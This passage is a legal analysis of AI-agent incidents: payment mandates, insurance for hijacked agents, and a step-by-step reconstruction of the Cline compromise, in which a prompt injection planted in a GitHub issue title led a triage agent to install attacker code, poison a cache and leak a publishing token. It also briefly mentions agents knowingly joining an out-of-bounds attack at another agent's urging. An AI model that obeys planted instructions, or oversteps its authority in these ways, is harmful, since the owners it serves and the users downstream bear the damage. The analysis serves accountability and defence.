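Payment companies want better evidence of what a user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses digitally signed statements called mandates. If the user is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an intent mandate that sets conditions such as a price limit.

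A cart mandate would probably have stopped the gift card purchase, because she would have seen the gift card before signing. An intent mandate for shoes under $120, signed on a device the agent can't control, would give her strong evidence that the agent exceeded its authority. A shop or bank that checked the mandate could also refuse the payment.

The card networks' schemes identify the agent but don't show whose instructions it was following. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests so that shops can distinguish it from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers, which tie each payment to a particular agent. A hijacked agent can still sign requests and use its own card number, so the shop would still trust it.

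If the hidden text had instead sent the agent to a fake shop selling shoes for $110, the purchase would have satisfied the intent mandate. The mandate would then help the bank, which could produce her signature as proof of authority. No American or EU payment statute specifically addresses whether a payment is authorized when the user set the conditions and an attacker chose the shop.

Shops also carry some of this risk, because they can lose the payment in a dispute after they have shipped the goods. They can expect little compensation from the company behind the agent. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's liability to a merchant at $1,000 and require merchants to indemnify OpenAI.

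### Which insurance might respond

A business can have several policies that might apply to a hijacked agent. The wording varies between insurers, so the table describes common terms.

| Policy | If an outsider hijacked the agent | If the agent made its own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Usually covers response costs and privacy claims, and often income lost after a security failure | Often covers privacy claims, but lost income only if the policy includes "system failure" |
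| Crime | May cover stolen money | Covers nothing, because nobody committed fraud |
| Professional liability | May cover clients' claims that a service or product failed | Similar |
| General liability | May cover injury and property damage | Similar |

For the leak of forty records, the retailer would first claim on its cyber policy. Privacy coverage often applies to any wrongful disclosure, so the insurer might pay whether the cause was a hidden paragraph or a mistyped address. If the retailer sued over a faulty harness, the builder would claim on its professional policy.

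The cause matters most under crime policies. Suppose hidden text in an email makes the retailer's agent pay a false refund of $20,000. Many crime policies cover money lost through fraudulent entry of data into the company's computer system. In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), New York's highest court held that such wording covered hacking, but not false information from authorized users. A health insurer therefore had no coverage for more than $18 million in bogus claims submitted through its normal system. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court applied that decision and still found coverage for a $4.8 million loss, because the thieves used computer code to make their emails appear to come from a colleague.

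The retailer would say that the hidden text took control of its agent, much as malicious code would. The insurer would reply that the attacker only sent a dishonest email to a public address. The retailer's argument seems stronger when the text gives the agent commands than when it only states a false fact, such as a changed bank account. If the agent had paid the wrong customer by its own mistake, the retailer would have no crime claim.

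### What the generative AI exclusions remove

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms for many American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add any of them to their liability policies.

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) from general liability policies |
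| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury from general liability policies |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which easily covers a language model that runs an agent. If an attacker hijacked a building's agent, turned off the heating and caused burst pipes, CG 40 47 would probably remove the owner's liability coverage for a neighbor's water damage. Most American courts read "arising out of" broadly, so the insurer wouldn't have to prove that the AI was the main cause. Showing that an outsider was to blame would not restore the coverage.

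The exclusions change much less for the forty customers. General liability doesn't normally cover purely financial loss, and since 2014 many insurers have added exclusions for leaks of personal data. The Verisk forms also don't apply to cyber, crime or professional policies, but some insurers have written their own exclusions for other policies. W. R. Berkley, for instance, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and directors' liability.

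Other insurers sell coverage for AI errors, but it may not cover a hijack. Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It pays only if the tool's performance falls below its initial level, so a mistake alone isn't enough. Losses from a hijacked agent might not qualify if the agent was just as easy to hijack on its first day.

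A policyholder generally has to prove that a loss fits the coverage, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If nobody kept the retailer's trace, the retailer may be unable to show that fraud caused the false refund. Its crime insurer could call the loss a software error, while a professional liability insurer could call it a theft. Preserved context and a counterfactual replay would be useful evidence against both arguments.

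Liability policies commonly exclude obligations that a company has only because it accepted them by contract, with some exceptions. The retailer's promise to reimburse the builder's $25,000 could therefore be uninsured even if the retailer's own $75,000 is covered.

An insurer that pays out can usually take over the policyholder's claims against others, which gives it another reason to investigate the cause. If the builder's harness was defective, the retailer's insurer could sue the builder. But the insurer gets only the rights the retailer had, so if the retailer's contract capped the builder's liability at twelve months' fees, that cap would also limit what the insurer could recover.

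## The Cline compromise of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of its command-line program. Installing this version also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The theft probably began three weeks earlier, when an outsider planted an instruction for a third agent, which Cline's staff used to sort incoming bug reports.

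### From an issue title to a stolen credential

Cline's staff develop the software on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a problem. Their sorting agent read and responded to each new issue. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, through an Anthropic component that lets Claude work inside GitHub's automated jobs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the sorting agent |
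| January 1, 2026 | Security researcher Adnan Khan privately reports that strangers can hijack it |
| January 28 | An unknown person opens an issue with an instruction planted in its title |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in unusual ways |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline |
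| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| February 17 | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0, which stays available for about eight hours |

Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how an attacker could get from an issue title to Cline's publishing credentials. Michael Bargury, one of the makers of an AI investigation tool called Raptor, later reconstructed the real attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that it had followed the same path:

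1. The title looked like a complaint about performance, but it told the agent to install a helper program before continuing. Cline's workflow copied the title straight into the agent's instructions.
2. The agent installed the program, which ran the attacker's code. The rest of the attack needed no further decisions from the model.
3. The code replaced files in a cache that GitHub shares among a project's automated jobs.
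4. The job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions loaded the altered files, which let the attacker's code copy that job's credentials.

The sorting agent never held the publishing credentials. Cline had limited the agent's GitHub permissions to reading the code and writing on issues, but had also given it a command line. A hijacked agent could use the command line to reach the cache and, through it, a job with much greater privileges. The credentials for nightly releases could also publish full releases.

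### What the records establish

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the flaw, the ignored report and the use of a stolen token (a credential for publishing software) on npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. It explains what an attacker could do with the flaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen.

| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
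|---|---|---|
| An outsider planted an instruction on January 28 | A public archive of GitHub activity | Established |
| The sorting agent followed it | Khan's tests on a copy of the project | Very likely |
| The attacker's code altered the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly jobs | Likely |
| A nightly job leaked the npm token | The known flaw, and the token's later misuse | Likely |
| Somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 | npm's records and Cline's admission | Established |
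| The same person planted the instruction and published the release | No direct evidence | Unproven |

The first row depends on a record that the attacker couldn't edit. About five minutes after opening the issue, the attacker closed it and changed the title to "user error". The issue later disappeared, but the public archive had kept the original title. GitHub had also kept the attacker's package files after the account disappeared, so Bargury could see what the agent had been told to install.

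Those files only fetched a script from another page, which the attacker had deleted. Bargury found no copy of the script, so outsiders don't know exactly what it did. Neither his account nor Khan's includes the sorting agent's trace from January 28. The attacker opened more test issues over the next three days and changed the script several times, so the first attempt may have failed.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes of its release on npm. An ordinary user account had published it instead of Cline's automated process, and it lacked the usual signed statement of where it was built. These records show that somebody bypassed the normal process, but not who. npm's connection logs for the token might help, but none are public.

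Bargury published some of his working sessions with Raptor as *Claude Code transcript* (2026). On February 18, Raptor had "LOW" confidence that the issue's author had also published the release, because it lacked direct evidence. Bargury's report, published the next day, attributed both acts to the same person with "HIGH" confidence. The lower rating fits the evidence better. Khan described the publisher only as "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw.

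Bargury's report also dates the credential theft to the minute the issue opened. If the token leaked through a nightly job, the theft couldn't have happened until that job next ran, about 22 hours later.

Raptor first concluded that Khan was behind the attack and that the release was a controlled demonstration, according to the *Claude Code transcript*. It reversed this after Khan identified his own test accounts and denied owning the attacker's. Raptor then rated its confidence in the denial as high, though a suspect's denial is weak evidence by itself. The case against Khan was also weak because it rested mainly on timing and technique, and anyone could have copied the technique from his public tests.

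The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the same chain and rightly says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent. Its sources include Khan's and Cline's reports, so its agreement with them isn't independent confirmation.

### Why this looks like compromise

The known facts fit compromise. An outsider wrote the bug report's title, and following it gave that outsider control of a machine working for Cline. Khan tested similar titles on his own copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted command every time. He doesn't say how many times he tried or describe any runs without the planted text. But an agent has little reason to install a stranger's package to sort a bug report, so the planted text's probability of necessity for the installation is probably close to 1.

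An investigator could test whether the title caused the model to ask to install the package by replaying the workflow with the same model and a simulated installation. The original title, the workflow's settings and the model's version number all survive. The replay wouldn't need the missing script, which ran only after the model had made the request. The replay couldn't show how the npm token leaked.

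An investigator would need evidence that the agent knew Cline would object to call this misalignment. The title presented the installation as a normal part of the job and told the agent to continue sorting afterward, which could easily have misled it. Without the trace, nobody can rule out that the agent recognized the trick and complied anyway, which would make the incident misalignment as well as compromise. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds, and the messages that recruited them came from other OpenAI agents.

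The token may have leaked in another way. In that case, the planted title would still be an attempted hijack, but the release would be an ordinary case of credential theft.

### Whether the added software was harmful

The main program was identical to the previous version, and the only change was a line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project that Cline calls "benign". In its security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline rates the severity as low but acknowledges that nobody had authorized the installation. Another OSV entry, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), nonetheless classifies the release as malicious code.

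Security companies also disagreed about the danger. Likhith warned that OpenClaw can run commands, read stored passwords and keep running after a restart, which would make it valuable to an attacker. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Plate (2026) found that the release didn't install or start OpenClaw's background service. He judged the impact low and told users they didn't need to replace their passwords.

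Plate's assessment of the immediate damage is more convincing because it describes what this release did rather than what OpenClaw can do. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the release fetched the latest version. Still, "benign" describes OpenClaw better than the attack, because the attacker ran unauthorized commands on strangers' computers and could have used the same access to steal their passwords.

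Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads. Plate's figure of 418,545 downloads a month works out at roughly 4,650 in eight hours, so Likhith's number is plausible. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts every download as a separate machine, but one person can download a package several times, and automated systems also download packages. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack didn't affect Cline's extensions for code editors. Cline found no evidence that anyone had exposed users' data.

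### The attacker

Whoever published the release acted intentionally, and so deserves more blame than anyone who was careless. Bargury thinks the issue's author was a bug hunter. The day before the attack on Cline, the same account had targeted a test project at the software company New Relic, which Bargury says had invited researchers to look for flaws. The harmless payload and the anonymous message to Khan are also consistent with someone who wanted to demonstrate a weakness.

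That motive would not excuse the release. An invitation from New Relic didn't cover Cline, and the people who installed version 2.3.0 hadn't agreed to take part in a demonstration.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies more clearly to this attacker than to the one who emailed the retailer's agent. Cline had let any GitHub user start its sorting agent, so the attacker could argue that opening an issue was permitted. The attacker would have a much harder time arguing that Cline had authorized the use of a stolen publishing token. Replacing files in the cache could also count as damage under the Act, because it harms the integrity of data.

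### Cline

As the deployer, Cline controlled the agent's permissions, received the warning and had to replace the stolen credentials. It made serious mistakes at each stage.

Cline's sorting agent had to read issues and reply to them, but Cline also gave it a command line and let strangers trigger it. Khan recommended restricting the agent to reading files and using a few GitHub commands. Cline could have done this at little cost, which makes it the cheapest avoider for this precaution. Khan also advised keeping caches out of any job that holds publishing credentials.

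Khan says he reported the flaw to Cline through GitHub and by email on January 1, and followed up three times, including a direct message to the chief executive. Only Khan's account supports the dates of the follow-ups, but Cline confirms the first report and admits that it didn't address the problem until February 9. The attacker planted the instruction 27 days after the first report, and couldn't have used this route if Cline had switched the agent off before then.

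The last and most direct failure was that Cline deleted the wrong npm token after Khan published the flaw, leaving the exposed one active. Its staff checked npm's token page for organizations, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On February 10, Khan passed on the warning that somebody still held working credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token, that an audit of past releases had found nothing unauthorized, and that users didn't need to act.

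Cline later told Khan that "we should have investigated that more carefully". Its staff could have tested whether the old token still worked. They could also have disabled all publishing by token. Plate notes that npm strongly recommends this for projects with an automated process. Either step could have prevented the release, even if the attacker had already stolen the token.

The case for negligence is therefore strong, and much of it doesn't depend on proving the prompt injection. Companies revoke exposed publishing tokens to prevent unauthorized publishing. Under section 34 of the Third Restatement, the attacker's crime wouldn't free Cline from liability, because that crime is the risk that made Cline's failure to revoke the token careless. Under section 14 of the Restatement's apportionment volume, Cline could also have to cover the attacker's share of any damages.

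Developers would have more trouble proving a loss that the law compensates. Most apparently lost only the time it took to remove OpenClaw. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and fear of future misuse may not be enough to sue in federal court. Cline may therefore owe very little, even though it was clearly careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive doesn't help developers either, because the release came too early to be covered.

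Cline has accepted much of the blame and hasn't tried to place it on the agent. According to grith, Cline has stopped using caches in jobs that handle credentials, added checks for replacing credentials, and started work on a formal process for handling vulnerability reports, with deadlines. These changes would be worthwhile whatever a court decided about fault.

### Anthropic

Anthropic supplied both the model that probably followed the instructions in the title and the component that ran the model. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic as an alleged developer of the system, which describes its role but doesn't establish fault.

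In Khan's tests, Claude followed the planted instruction every time, which counts against the model. But Cline's workflow made the attack harder to resist by copying the title into the agent's instructions. Training a model to distrust text fetched by its tools gives less protection when the user's own request contains a stranger's text.

The case against the component depends on its design. Cline chose the settings that opened the agent to everyone and gave it a command line. Anthropic could have made the component reject that combination or require an extra confirmation, and customers who bring a design claim could propose either restriction as a reasonable alternative. Khan notes that Aikido Security had publicly described this type of misconfiguration, so the risk was foreseeable.

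Anthropic's responsibility still looks smaller than Cline's. Anthropic didn't choose these permissions, nothing suggests it received Khan's warning, and it had no control over the npm token. If Anthropic's standard commercial terms applied, Cline might have to defend Anthropic against claims from developers, because Cline's workflow submitted the title as an input.

### GitHub and npm

GitHub's rules for caches made the attack easier. Any job on a project's main branch could use the shared cache, even if its settings never mentioned caching. In November 2025, GitHub also began removing old cache entries as soon as a project exceeded its storage limit, instead of once a day. Khan explains that this let an attacker push out the genuine files and replace them within minutes.

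GitHub could separate the caches of low-privilege and high-privilege jobs for every project at once, which makes it a good candidate for the cheapest avoider of cache poisoning. Projects that rely on sharing caches between these jobs would lose some speed. Cline could also have protected itself by not using the cache in its release jobs.

npm's token page contributed more directly, because Cline's staff relied on it when they concluded that no tokens remained. A security page that omits working credentials can mislead even careful users. npm also continued to accept tokens for a project that already had a safer way to publish. These choices deserve criticism, but Cline had a specific warning that its credentials still worked, and there is no sign that npm did.

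A negligence claim against either platform would be difficult. Both offer general-purpose services, so a court might find that they, like the fertilizer manufacturer, owed no duty. Cline may have a better claim under its contracts with them, depending on the terms.

### The researcher

Khan reported the flaw privately, tested it on his own copy and waited 39 days before publishing. The attacker planted the instruction 12 days before his article appeared, so the article can't have inspired that attempt. The article led to the agent's removal within 30 minutes.

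However, his tests may have helped the attacker. Khan confirmed that his copy of the project had been public until recently, and Bargury found test instructions there from January 2. The title used against Cline closely resembled them. Raptor gave the theory that the attacker had copied them a medium confidence rating, which seems reasonable. Khan had also published a cache-poisoning tool, and he thinks the attacker may have used it.

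Khan could easily have kept the tests private, so he was the person best able to prevent that leak. But he had no control over Cline's permissions or tokens, and he warned Cline repeatedly. Even if the attacker learned the method from him, Khan deserves far less blame than Cline, which left the flaw open.

### The developers who installed it

The developers installed an official package from its normal source. Plate suggests checking whether a new version still has its signed statement of origin, but acknowledges that this is practical only for packages a developer installs directly. Those packages often bring in hundreds or thousands of others. StepSecurity, which sells security software, recommends waiting a couple of days before installing any new version. That would have avoided this release, but it would delay urgent security fixes.

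These developers deserve little of the blame. They had no reason to suspect version 2.3.0, and no control over the agent or the token. A company that installed that version on a sensitive server without any review might bear some responsibility for its own losses, but its customers would not.

### Facts that could change the assessments

| Party | New fact that would matter most | Effect |
|---|---|---|
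| Attacker | Someone other than the issue's author published the release | The issue's author might answer for the hijack and any theft, but not necessarily for the release |
| Cline | Its staff had read Khan's report in January and knowingly left the agent running | Carelessness would become conscious disregard of a known danger |
| Anthropic | Its own setup guide had recommended these settings | Its share of the fault would rise sharply |
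| GitHub and npm | npm knew that its page hid working tokens from customers | npm would have had a specific warning of the problem that misled Cline |
| Khan | The attacker had never seen his public tests | The main criticism of his conduct would disappear |
| Developers | Somebody had used the unwanted OpenClaw installations to steal data | They would have a much stronger claim for compensation |
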